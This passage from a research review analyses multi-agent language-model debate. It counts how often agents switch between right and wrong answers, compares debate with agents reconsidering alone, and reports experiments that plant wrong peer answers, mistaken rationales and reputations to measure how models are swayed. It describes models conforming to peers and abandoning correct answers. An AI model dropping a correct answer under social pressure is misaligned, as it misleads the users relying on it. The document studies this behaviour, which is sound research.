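Agents in a correct majority ended with the correct answer in more than 97% of cases for every model, so h was below 3%. The models differed sharply when the majority was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped from a wrong majority in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in the standard team.

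For Gemini 2.5 Flash, b is 34.4% and h is below 3%, so the break-even accuracy for its majority answers is above 92%. For Flash-Lite, the same calculation shows only that the break-even accuracy is above 55%. These rates combine majorities of two with unanimous groups, in which no peer offers a different answer.

Agents outside a majority kept correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Wu and colleagues call this the "minority correction asymmetry" and interpret it as a bias toward the agent's initial position. It does not by itself show that agents favour the truth. The share of correct answers an agent keeps is 1 − h, so the finding is that 1 − h exceeds b, or that h and b add up to less than 100%.

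If a minority agent abandons 30% of its correct answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, it keeps correct answers far more often than it corrects wrong ones, yet it is more likely to leave a right answer than a wrong one. An agent that abandons 20% and corrects 30% shows the same asymmetry but is more likely to leave a wrong answer. Even an agent that changes its answer at random in a third of cases would show the asymmetry. The finding is therefore evidence that minority agents tend to keep their answers, but it doesn't show whether they are more likely to leave right answers or wrong ones.

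#### What went with success

Teams rarely reversed a wrong majority, but these reversals had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy, and the association grew with the size of the puzzle. Losing a correct majority had a negative association with accuracy, which also strengthened as puzzles grew. The direction of both associations is unsurprising, because these switches change the number of correct roles. The size of the associations suggests that a few reversals on hard puzzles account for much of the gain.

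In a separate regression on 745 debates, a team's initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of its final accuracy. Teams that began without a clear majority on some roles scored about 8.5 percentage points higher than otherwise similar teams on the share of roles they got right. This fits the idea that correction requires some disagreement. A second full pass through the players made no significant difference.

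Wu and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-R1 to rate the soundness of agents' reasons for agreeing and disagreeing. Agents that followed highly rated reasons ended up correct in more than 90% of cases, while for most models, agents that didn't were correct in less than 55%. These results are weaker evidence that good arguments produce good flips than they appear, because DeepSeek-R1 saw the correct solution before rating and was instructed to give low marks to an agent that argued against a correct peer. This made highly rated arguments more likely to support the right answer, so agents that followed them would tend to end up correct whether or not the reasoning persuaded them.

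Surprisingly, on eight-player puzzles, teammates ended up correct in 80% of cases after GPT-5-mini supplied reasoning rated as high-quality in the same ratings, compared with 93% after GPT-4.1-mini did. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker teammates can't judge the quality of a strong model's argument. Alternatively, GPT-4.1-mini may have produced sound arguments mainly on easier steps, which its teammates would also have found easier.

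### Debates about whether an answer is correct

The judges in *SLMJury* see the question, a reference answer and the solution they must assess. In the debates, three agents give separate verdicts, then criticise one another's reasoning and revise for up to five rounds.

Seven groups of small models debated under the standard limit on response length, and all seven scored 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points lower than their best member did alone. The largest loss came from mixing models. Qwen3-4B scored 87.81% alone, Qwen3-1.7B 85.96% and Qwen2.5-3B 76.89%, but together they scored 84.52%, lower than either of the two better judges alone.

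In the group of three Qwen3-4B agents, which differed only in the randomness of their responses, correct agents adopted their peers' verdict in 35–40% of initially split cases. That rate is high for agents that could consult a reference answer, but it can't by itself explain the fall in accuracy. *SLMJury* describes these flips as cases where a correct agent faced two opposing arguments. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the majority was already wrong in those cases, and the correct agent's flip didn't change the result of the vote. The vote becomes wrong only when an agent leaves a correct majority, and *SLMJury* gives no separate rate for that.

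It also doesn't give the rate at which a lone wrong agent joins two correct peers. If that rate were also 35–40%, the agents would be following the majority equally often whether it was right or wrong. A much higher rate would mean they could tell good criticism from bad. Without that rate, the reported figure shows that Qwen3-4B often switches when outnumbered, but not that it switches more readily to wrong answers than to right ones.

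### Evidence from stronger models

No one appears to have published counts of harmful and beneficial flips in debates among the frontier models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6, both released in 2025. In 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a correct majority became a wrong one 253 times. The most susceptible models lost more than a tenth of their initially correct majorities.

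Li and colleagues also ran models in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. All eleven sets of results from that mode contained both lost majorities and corrected ones, so reasoning before answering did not eliminate harmful flips. The net changes in these debates are typically small, which makes it hard to generalise about their direction.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 2026 models, but on 50 opinion questions with no correct answer. The debaters were three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In two-agent debates, agents chose a different option in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, depending on whether the two were the same model, from the same family or from different families. Including the three-agent debates, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial one.

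The instructions changed the agents' wording far more than their choice of answers. When agents were told to be friendly, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the peer, depending on the group. When they were told to be hostile, only 9.5% to 19.3% did. The amount of agreement or argument in a transcript is therefore a poor guide to the number of flips, so researchers have to record the agents' actual answers.

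The newest models may flip more often on factual questions than on opinion questions, which contain no mistake for a peer to find. On an arithmetic problem, the same models might change their answers often, and for good reason. If they flipped as rarely there as they do on opinion questions, debate would seldom turn wrong answers right or right answers wrong.

### Whether peers caused the change

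Flip counts can include changes that peers did not cause, because agents also change their answers when they reconsider alone. In the debates of Batra and colleagues, groups that began with a wrong majority ended unanimously on that same wrong answer in 76% of cases, for both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without any communication, the figures were still 54% and 43%, respectively.

Flip counts also depend on whose answer is taken as the starting one. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares the labels given by a panel of agents with those of a single reference model. Where the two differed, the panel was right in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. These differences are not flips, because the reference answer didn't come from an agent that later joined the debate. With a different reference model, several of the differences between panel and reference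 changed sign. The shortfalls in *SLMJury* have a similar weakness, since they come from comparing a debate with a separate run of a single judge.

Wynn and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same agents' initial answers. But their design can't show how many harmful flips and how many beneficial flips the agents would have made on a second attempt without peers. Those two numbers may differ, so the surplus of harmful flips could be larger or smaller than the surplus that peers caused.

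### Whether a correct answer was available

Many agents stayed wrong in the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, but a transition count doesn't show whether any of their peers had given a correct answer. In a group of three Mistrals on MMLU, a wrong agent would have two wrong peers about 44% of the time even if their errors were independent. In a group of two Mistrals and a GPT-4o-mini, a wrong Mistral would usually have at least one correct peer.

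*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) examines 100 difficult arithmetic problems that ten copies of Ministral, a small model, got wrong as a group after debating but right when they revised their answers separately. In the first round of debate, at least one agent had the correct answer on 96 of these problems, and a majority had it on 56. The common explanation that no agent knew the answer therefore applies to only four of the failures. But the sample includes only problems that the model could solve and the debate got wrong, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a correct answer is available in debates generally.

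Availability, the share of problems on which at least one agent is correct, can also shrink during a debate. In the Ministral debates, it fell from 59.3% in round 2 to 53.0% in round 3. So on at least 6% of the problems, every agent that had the right answer in round 2 gave it up in round 3, leaving no correct answer for any agent to adopt in the next round.

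## Debates compared with agents that reconsider alone

Measuring how many flips peers cause requires a *reflection control*, in which the same agents answer the same questions again without seeing their peers' answers. Three 2026 studies of GPT-4o and several small open models include this control. In all three, agents changed some answers without any debate, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

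### One first answer, three second answers

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but the copies still disagreed on 1,048 questions. Second answers were missing for eight of these, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each agent then answered the question again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer. The first prompt contained the question, the agent's first answer and a request to reconsider. The second added the four peers' answers, and the third also added their reasoning. None of the prompts mentioned a majority or how reliable the peers were.

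| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own previous answer | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Peers' answers as well | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

The agents' initial accuracy on these questions was 36.9%. It rose by 9 points when they read their peers' reasoning and by 5.3 points when they reconsidered alone.

When GPT-4o agents reconsidered alone, they abandoned 23.6% of their correct answers and corrected 22.2% of their wrong ones. They still made more beneficial flips (727) than harmful ones (452) because they started with many more wrong answers than right ones. Another 744 flips were from one wrong answer to another. At these rates, reconsidering improves accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below about 48%, as it was here.

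The prompts showed an agent its previous answer but not its reasoning, so in the third call it read four peers' arguments without its own. This may make the agents easier to sway than in an ordinary debate, where an agent also rereads its own reasoning.

### Separating the effect of peers

Agents changed 46.9% of their answers after seeing their peers' answers and 37.0% when reconsidering alone. The difference of about ten points is the simplest estimate of the peers' effect, but opposite changes cancel out in it. In 1,094 cases an agent changed its answer only when it saw its peers' answers, and in 581 cases only when it was alone. In some of those 581 cases, the agent may have kept its answer in the debate because a peer agreed with it.

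Hao and colleagues count *strict conformity* if an agent keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but adopts a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 960 (29.3%) did so. Of these 960 switches, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

The count would have been much higher without the control. Agents that saw their peers' answers adopted one of them 2,141 times, and 501 of those switches were harmful. In 206 of those 501 cases, the agent also abandoned its correct answer when it reconsidered alone, so it might have lost that answer even without peer influence.

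Strict conformity doesn't fully remove the effect of chance, because it relies on a single call without peers. An agent that could give either of two answers may keep its answer in one call and change it in the next. If every agent had a 37% chance of changing its answer on any call, 37% of those that kept it the first time would change it the second time, with or without peers. That is more than the 33.4% that actually changed after seeing their peers' answers.

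Some agents change their answers much more readily than others. About 70% of the agents that changed their answer alone also changed it after seeing their peers' answers. The number of chance flips among the "stable" agents should therefore be lower than in this calculation, but measuring it would require a second control call. The opposite error is also possible, because an agent that happened to change its answer alone may still have followed its peers in the other call.

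An experiment with the temperature setting suggests that chance does not explain most strict conformity. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that agents changed when reconsidering alone from 39.2% to 47.3%, while strict conformity fell from 29.2% to 27.0%. If most of the conforming switches had been random, they should have become more common too.

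Batra and colleagues also looked for the influence of peers by making agents choose an answer after reading the messages for a round but before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, this forced choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases in debates, but in only 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B.

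Many flips in debate were predictable before the agent began to reason, while most flips by agents reconsidering alone emerged during the reasoning. This may be partly because a debate prompt contains the rival answer, which the model can repeat at once, whereas a lone agent sees only its own previous response.

### Asking again and asking to reconsider

The instruction given to an agent reconsidering alone can itself cause flips. Hao and colleagues collected three first answers from GPT-4o to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, then showed the model each answer again under two instructions, in otherwise identical prompts. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when told "Please answer this question again" and 16.7% when told "Please reconsider this question".

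Any two of the three first answers differed 22.4% of the time, although GPT-4o had received the same prompt each time. Seeing a previous answer therefore made GPT-4o more consistent, and asking it to reconsider undid more than half of that effect.

All three conditions in the main experiment used the word "reconsider", so the comparison between them is fair. But the 37.0% shouldn't be taken as the rate at which GPT-4o naturally changes its answers. A neutral instruction would probably have produced fewer flips in the control and left more agents in the stable group, which would also have changed the strict conformity rate by an unknown amount. The re-asking test used different questions, including ones on which the agents had agreed, so its rates can't replace those in the main results.

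### Whether peers correct more than they corrupt

At first sight, strict conformity affected correct and wrong agents almost equally. Of the 1,466 correct agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 20.1% adopted a peer's wrong answer in debate. Of the 1,811 wrong agents that kept theirs, 19.3% adopted a peer's correct answer.

However, only 920 of those wrong agents had a correct peer to follow. Of these, 37.9% switched to the right answer, nearly twice the rate at which correct agents switched to a wrong one. This comparison is also flawed, because correct agents had more support from their peers. Among correct agents, 52% had three of their four peers agreeing with them, compared with 29% of the wrong agents in this group.

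To remove that difference, Hao and colleagues calculated both rates separately for each level of peer support. They then averaged each rate across the levels, using the same weights for correct and wrong agents. Each level's weight is the share of all agents in the comparison that had that level of support.

| Peers who agreed with the agent | Correct agents adopting a wrong answer | Wrong agents adopting the correct answer | Weight |
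|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 43.5% |
| Weighted average | 24.4% | 33.1% | |

After adjustment for peer support, beneficial adoption exceeds harmful adoption by 8.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 13.4). The gap was almost 18 points before the adjustment, so the difference in peer support accounted for about half of it.

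The row for three supporters gives the most even comparison. Every agent there had three peers who agreed with it and one who dissented, and it was three times as likely to switch to the dissenter's answer when the dissenter was right as when the dissenter was wrong. In the row for agents without support, harmful switches were more likely than beneficial ones, but correct and wrong agents faced different choices. All four peers of an isolated correct agent were wrong, and adopting any of their answers counted as harmful. An isolated wrong agent might have had one correct peer and three wrong ones, and only a switch to the correct answer counted as beneficial.

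Reading the peers' reasoning raised the weighted average to 32.1% for harmful adoption and 40.4% for beneficial adoption. The gap stayed at about eight points, so the reasoning made agents switch more often but no better at choosing when to switch. Correct agents with no support adopted a wrong answer in 95.9% of cases. Another 487 agents kept their answers both when reconsidering alone and after seeing their peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Of these switches, 166 were harmful, 146 were beneficial and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

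The eight-point advantage doesn't prove that GPT-4o recognises correct answers. When agents reconsidered alone, wrong agents changed 44.8% of their answers, compared with 23.6% for correct agents. A wrong agent that kept its answer in one call may therefore still have been more likely than a correct agent to change it. The adjustment equalises the number of supporters but doesn't account for this difference.

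#### Other models and benchmarks

The evidence that flips favor one direction is much weaker outside this sample. Hao and colleagues counted strict conformity in eight combinations of model and benchmark. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and AGIEval consists of questions from human exams. The last column gives the share of harmful and beneficial flips that were beneficial, with a 95% interval.

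| Model and benchmark | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 295 | 349 | 54.2% (50.5–57.9) |
| GPT-4o, GPQA-Diamond | 26 | 40 | 60.6% (47.8–73.9) |
| GPT-4o, BBEH | 42 | 53 | 55.8% (46.0–65.2) |
| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 45 | 47 | 51.1% (41.6–60.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MMLU-Pro | 39 | 40 | 50.6% (37.7–63.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPQA-Diamond | 11 | 16 | 59.3% (39.3–80.0) |
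| Qwen3-Plus, MMLU-Pro | 37 | 39 | 51.3% (38.0–64.5) |
| Qwen3-Plus, GPQA-Diamond | 6 | 12 | 66.7% (47.0–85.7) |

Beneficial flips outnumbered harmful ones in every row, but only the first row's interval excludes an even split. The agreement among the eight results is weaker evidence than it appears because several come from the same model or the same questions. The counts also do not account for how many agents started out wrong or had a correct peer. The adjustment for peer support applies only to the first row.

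The models differed widely in how often they changed their answers. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers. Subtracting its first rate from its second would give a peer effect of minus 26 points, even though 169 Qwen3-Plus agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone adopted a peer's answer. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers limited the variation in a model that is unstable when asked to reconsider.

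### The effect on the group's answer

Individual gains in the GPT-4o debates did not make the majority vote more accurate than when agents reconsidered alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the initial vote was right 76.22% of the time. This rose to 77.35% both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read their peers' reasoning, and to 77.18% when they saw only their peers' answers.

Reading the peers' reasoning made 107 group answers right that were wrong when the agents reconsidered alone, and made 107 right answers wrong, so the totals were identical. These changes affected a fifth of the questions on which the agents had disagreed, though two runs of reconsidering alone would also differ on some of them. Reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) than reconsidering alone.

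Batra and colleagues also found small effects on group accuracy, using three copies of a small model and three rounds of debate. Their reflection control used the same message as the debate in each round, but without the peers' responses. The questions covered knowledge, moral judgment and safety, so the "correct" response to some was to refuse a harmful request.

Debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 points on both Qwen3.5-9B (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma-4-E4B. Llama-3.1-8B went from 77.3% to 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. The fall is close to the 3.8 points that three copies of the same model lost on MMLU in experiments by Wynn and colleagues.

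Debate's gains over the reflection control, in which agents reconsidered alone, were inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. Llama did better in debate than alone because its accuracy fell when it reconsidered by itself. So if a group is less accurate after a debate than in its initial vote, the agents' influence on each other is not necessarily the cause.

These comparisons include only questions on which the program could read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers count as wrong and were most common in the initial round, so including them would have raised the apparent gain from debate to about three points.

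#### Teams of ten

*The Cost of Consensus* reports a less favourable result for debate. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debates, each agent read its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the reflection control, each agent saw only its own previous answer.

The researchers used two sets of difficult questions. GSM-Hard consists of school arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, while all the other tests used 100 questions. The researchers ran each test three times.

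| Model and questions | Average agent, debate | Average agent, alone | Group vote, debate | Group vote, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4% | 37.3% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 59.0% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
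| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

The debating group was less accurate in every row, although the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. The significance tests appear to count repeated runs of the same question as separate results, which would make the other differences look more certain than they are. The average agent, however, did better in debate in three of the six rows.

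In some other settings, debate did better than reconsidering alone. When the researchers raised Qwen's temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, its groups scored 61.7% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 60.0% when the agents reconsidered alone. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the figures on MMLU-Hard were 90.0% and 87.0%. Over the two revisions, changes from wrong to right amounted to 4.8% of all that model's answers, and changes from right to wrong to 0.9%. On GSM-Hard, however, the same model scored 72.0% after debate and 73.6% alone.

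Results for mixed teams also varied. A team of five Llamas and five Ministrals scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate, compared with 50.0% when the agents reconsidered separately. On MMLU-Hard, the same team scored 6.5 points lower with debate than with separate reconsideration. A mixture of Qwen and Llama did worse with debate on both sets. These results come from single runs on 100 questions, so the large gain for Llama and Ministral should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

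### Shared errors and effective voters

Voting helps when agents make different mistakes, because the agents that are right can outvote the one that is wrong. Debate reduces this benefit. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous errors were more common after debate than after reflection in all three models. The rate was 9.8% of questions after debate and 6.6% after reflection for Qwen, 19.2% and 11.8% for Llama, and 3.6 percentage points higher after debate for Gemma.

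Unanimous errors can increase even as accuracy rises, because the vote doesn't change when a lone correct agent adopts its two peers' wrong answer. But the user no longer sees a disagreement that might have been a warning. After debate, Qwen's groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions, and on about nine-tenths of those all three agents gave the same wrong answer.

Groups that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous usually settled on the initial majority's answer, doing so in 76% of cases on Qwen, 73% on Llama and 83% on Gemma. For Qwen and Gemma, the share was nearly the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. For Llama, it was 64% when the final answer was right and 80% when it was wrong, so groups that ended right had more often abandoned the initial majority's answer.

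Batra and colleagues measure the loss of independence as a number of *effective voters*. Suppose each of n agents scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with variance σ². If the agents are independent, their average score has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The effective number of voters is the number of independent agents whose average would have this same variance, namely n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For three agents this is

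effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The result is 3 when the agents' errors are uncorrelated, 1.5 when their correlation ρ is 0.5, and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together.

After three rounds of debate, the value was 1.07 for all three models, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. After reflection it was 1.31 for Qwen, 1.62 for Llama and 1.27 for Gemma. Even these values are far below 3, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions.

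The difference is clearer on questions where the agents disagreed at first. On these questions, the number of effective voters after three rounds was 1.18 with debate and 2.34 with reflection for Qwen, 1.15 and 1.80 for Llama, and 1.33 and 2.25 for Gemma. After twelve rounds, it ranged across the models from 1.02 to 1.07 with debate and from 1.70 to 2.10 with reflection. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

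A low number of effective voters means that a vote after the debate adds little to any one agent's answer. It does not by itself mean that debate made the answers worse, because three agents that all adopt the right answer also become correlated.

With ten agents, voting also helped less after debate than after agents reconsidered alone in five of the six rows, all except Ministral on MMLU-Hard. When Qwen agents reconsidered GSM-Hard problems alone, their vote was 7.0 points more accurate than the average agent. After debate, it was only 2.7 points more accurate. This smaller gap is why the group's vote lost about two points from debate even though the average agent gained about two.

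### Reading text about a different question

Debate also makes the prompt longer, which can disrupt a model even if the added text doesn't persuade it. *The Cost of Consensus* controls for this by having agents revise their answers after reading solutions to unrelated problems from the same dataset.

On GSM-Hard, Ministral's groups scored 48.3% when the agents reconsidered alone, 31.3% after they read irrelevant solutions and 20.7% after debate. Irrelevant text therefore lowered the score by 17 points, more than half of the 27.6-point gap between reconsidering alone and debating. In the last round of those debates, agents abandoned 70.0% of the correct answers they had held in the round before. Because irrelevant text also lowered accuracy, those flips cannot all be attributed to persuasion or conformity.

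Qwen's results give the clearest comparison of harmful flip rates. In the last round on GSM-Hard, its agents changed 6.9% of their correct answers to wrong ones in debate, 6.2% when reconsidering alone and 7.1% after reading irrelevant solutions. The agents lost correct answers at nearly the same rate without peers, so an experimenter looking only at the debates could overestimate the influence of peers.

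Having agents read irrelevant solutions is an imperfect control. Groups of Qwen agents scored 63.2% after reading them, higher than after debate or reflection. The solutions were sensible arithmetic, and the agents may have picked up useful methods from them. The control also used less text than the debates, about 13,400 tokens per problem compared with 18,200.

A limit on the length of the agents' own responses had an even larger effect on one result. When Ministral could write only 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of its responses in the last round of debate ended before giving a final answer. Debate then appeared 26.3 points worse than reflection. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points. A scoring program that treats an unfinished response as wrong would record harmful flips by agents that never chose a different answer.

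*The Cost of Consensus* also reports "modal sycophancy" rates as high as 85.5% for the three main models, but these are not flip rates because they include agents that held their peers' most common answer from the start. In the first revision by the Qwen3-8B reasoning model on MMLU-Hard, 95.6% of agents matched their peers' most common answer, although only 5.2% had changed their own. The strict conformity measure excludes agents that already agreed with everyone.

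### Reading flip counts without a control

Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate when Batra and colleagues had it reconsider alone, so it may have lost some of its correct answers in Wynn and colleagues' debates for reasons unrelated to its peers. That share is uncertain because the two studies used different questions and prompts.

Debate can also look far better than it is when a study doesn't compare it with agents that reconsider alone. On GSM-Hard, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent solved 25.6% of the problems on its first attempt, while ten debating agents reached 58.8%. A vote on the ten initial answers could have reached at most 39.7%, because none of the agents was right on the other problems. Debate therefore seems to have added at least 19 points, but in *The Cost of Consensus*, agents that revised their answers alone reached 61.0%, a gain of at least 21 points. Wu and colleagues also gave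 agents extra attempts, so the large gains on their logic puzzles may have come from those attempts rather than from debate.

The flip rate in the last round can also be misleading. When ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B debated GSM-Hard problems, none of the correct answers became wrong between the second round and the third. By then, 96.5% of agents gave their group's most common answer, and no group changed its answer again. The groups still finished at 58.6% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for agents that reconsidered alone. The harmful flip rate was zero in the last round because the agents had stopped changing their answers, and the accuracy gap had already opened by then.

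## Experiments that plant peers' answers and arguments

A reflection control separates the effect of peers from the effect of a second attempt, but it doesn't show which features of the peers' messages matter. In an ordinary debate these features vary together. For example, the peer with the longest argument may also have the right answer. Some researchers therefore write the peer messages themselves or choose each peer's answer. They can then give a model the same question and first answer several times and change only, say, the number of correct peers or the reasons a peer offers.

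In these experiments, the experimenter decides how often the peers are wrong and how well they argue. The flip rates therefore measure a model's response to a particular message, but they don't measure how often a debate would produce that message. For this reason, a harmful flip rate of 60% from such an experiment shouldn't be used in the formula for the net change in accuracy.

### Adding correct peers one at a time

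When Hao and colleagues raised the number of correct peers from none to three out of four, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 89.2%. The planted peers gave answers without reasons. GPT-4o had initially answered all 250 questions wrong and kept its answers when reconsidering alone, so these figures show how often it switched from wrong to right.

The cleanest comparison is between no correct peer and one, because the majority for the wrong answer stays the same size. Hao and colleagues started with three peers who agreed on a wrong answer and a fourth who gave a different wrong answer, then replaced only the fourth answer with the correct one. This change raised the rate to 14.0%, a gain of 8.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 12.0). The second correct peer added 47.2 points, but it also ended the majority for the wrong answer. If agents could recognise the right answer on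 sight, the first correct peer would have produced the largest gain.

Another test used 14,055 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly. In each case, three planted peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the correct answer. GPT-4o switched away from its correct answer in 5.05% of cases, and Qwen3-Plus did so in 2.91%.

Under the same three-to-one split, GPT-4o corrected 14.0% of its wrong answers and lost about 5% of its right ones. But the two tests used very different questions. Copies of GPT-4o had disagreed on all 250 questions in the first test and agreed on at least 2,000 of the 3,049 in the second. How far a majority sways GPT-4o depends heavily on the question. In the ordinary debates on disputed questions, correct agents with one supporter among four peers adopted a wrong answer in 41.6% of cases. In the planted test, with the same head count, GPT-4o adopted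 the majority's wrong answer in 4.05% of cases.

### Four ways of presenting one wrong answer

Hao and colleagues also varied what a single peer said in favour of a wrong answer. The prompt gave the correct answer as the agent's own previous answer and asked it to answer again. The question and the peer's wrong answer stayed the same, but the peer's message took four forms:

- It stated the answer.
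- It asserted that the answer was correct.
- It added generic text, which called the option suitable and relevant without touching on the subject matter.
- It gave a plausible but mistaken rationale specific to the question. One of these argued that a standard statistical model of market volatility captures the way price falls raise volatility more than price rises do, which the standard model doesn't.

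DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus received the same material. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer asserted to be correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer almost two thirds of the time when a peer simply stated it, but two features of the design inflate that figure. First, Hao and colleagues selected the 100 questions behind the 500 cases because GPT-4o had appeared to lose correct answers on them after reading peers' reasoning. Second, the "previous answer" in the prompt was often not GPT-4o's own. In 193 cases, GPT-4o had originally chosen the wrong answer that the peer now proposed, so adopting it meant returning to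 its original answer. Even if GPT-4o did so in all 193, it adopted the wrong answer in at least 129 of the other 307 cases (42%) when the peer simply stated it, and in at least 242 (79%) when the peer gave a specific rationale.

The differences between messages are more reliable than the absolute adoption rates, because all four messages were tested on the same cases. However, the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific rationale was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. Length alone can't explain the results, since the generic text halved adoption in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but length may have contributed to the effect of the specific rationale.

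That rationale raised adoption more than the generic text did in all three models, by 8.8 points in GPT-4o, 25.4 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 in Qwen3-Plus. The effect of generic text is less dependable, even within GPT-4o. In another GPT-4o run with different materials, generic text raised adoption by only 2.0 points over a bare statement, while the specific rationale added a further 12.2. All the planted answers were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a sound rationale would have persuaded the models more than a mistaken one.

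### A peer's answer and its reasoning

Flip counts register only the messages that push an agent all the way to a new answer. Batra and colleagues also measured smaller shifts in Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They ended the prompt at the point where the model would write the letter of its final answer, and read off the probability of each letter. If X is the agent's previous answer and Y is the answer of a peer that disagrees, the *logit margin* is

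m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

At a margin of zero, the two answers are equally likely. A negative margin means the old answer is more likely, and each increase of one logit multiplies the odds of the peer's answer against the old one by about 2.7. For example, an agent with a margin of −2 gives the peer's answer 12% of the two answers' combined probability. A shift of 0.59 logits raises this to 20%, and a shift of 1.31 raises it to 33%. The agent would not flip in either case if it always chose the more likely answer.

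Batra and colleagues split the peers' messages, showing models either only the final answers or only the reasoning. For Qwen, the answers raised the margin by an average of 0.59 logits and the reasoning raised it by 1.31, so reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined. For Gemma, reasoning accounted for 60%.

For Qwen, the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning added up to roughly the effect of the full message. For Llama, their sum was 0.69 logits smaller than the full effect, and for Gemma it was 0.43 logits larger. The "reasoning" version was the peer's response with only the final-answer line removed. Reasoning usually reveals its conclusion, so some of the influence attributed to the argument may come from the answer.

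A rise in the margin means only that the agent moved toward its peer, which may have been right or wrong. Of the 2,400 questions in the benchmark, 700 have no reference answer. These results show what makes a message influential, but not whether that influence improves answers.

### Track record and professional status

Batra and colleagues tested the effect of a peer's reputation by describing the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or a member of the public. They also described the peer's track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown.

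| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | +0.077 logits | +0.011 | +0.793 |
| From poor to strong track record | +0.560 logits | +0.876 | +1.905 |

The better track record raised the odds that a model gave the peer's answer by a factor of about 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Status made almost no difference to Qwen or Llama but roughly doubled the odds in Gemma. In all three models, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

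A "strong" versus a "poor" track record may be a starker contrast than a professor versus a layperson, so Batra and colleagues scaled the two contrasts to the same size before copying parts of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. Track record still had about four times the effect of status in Qwen, 14 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma.

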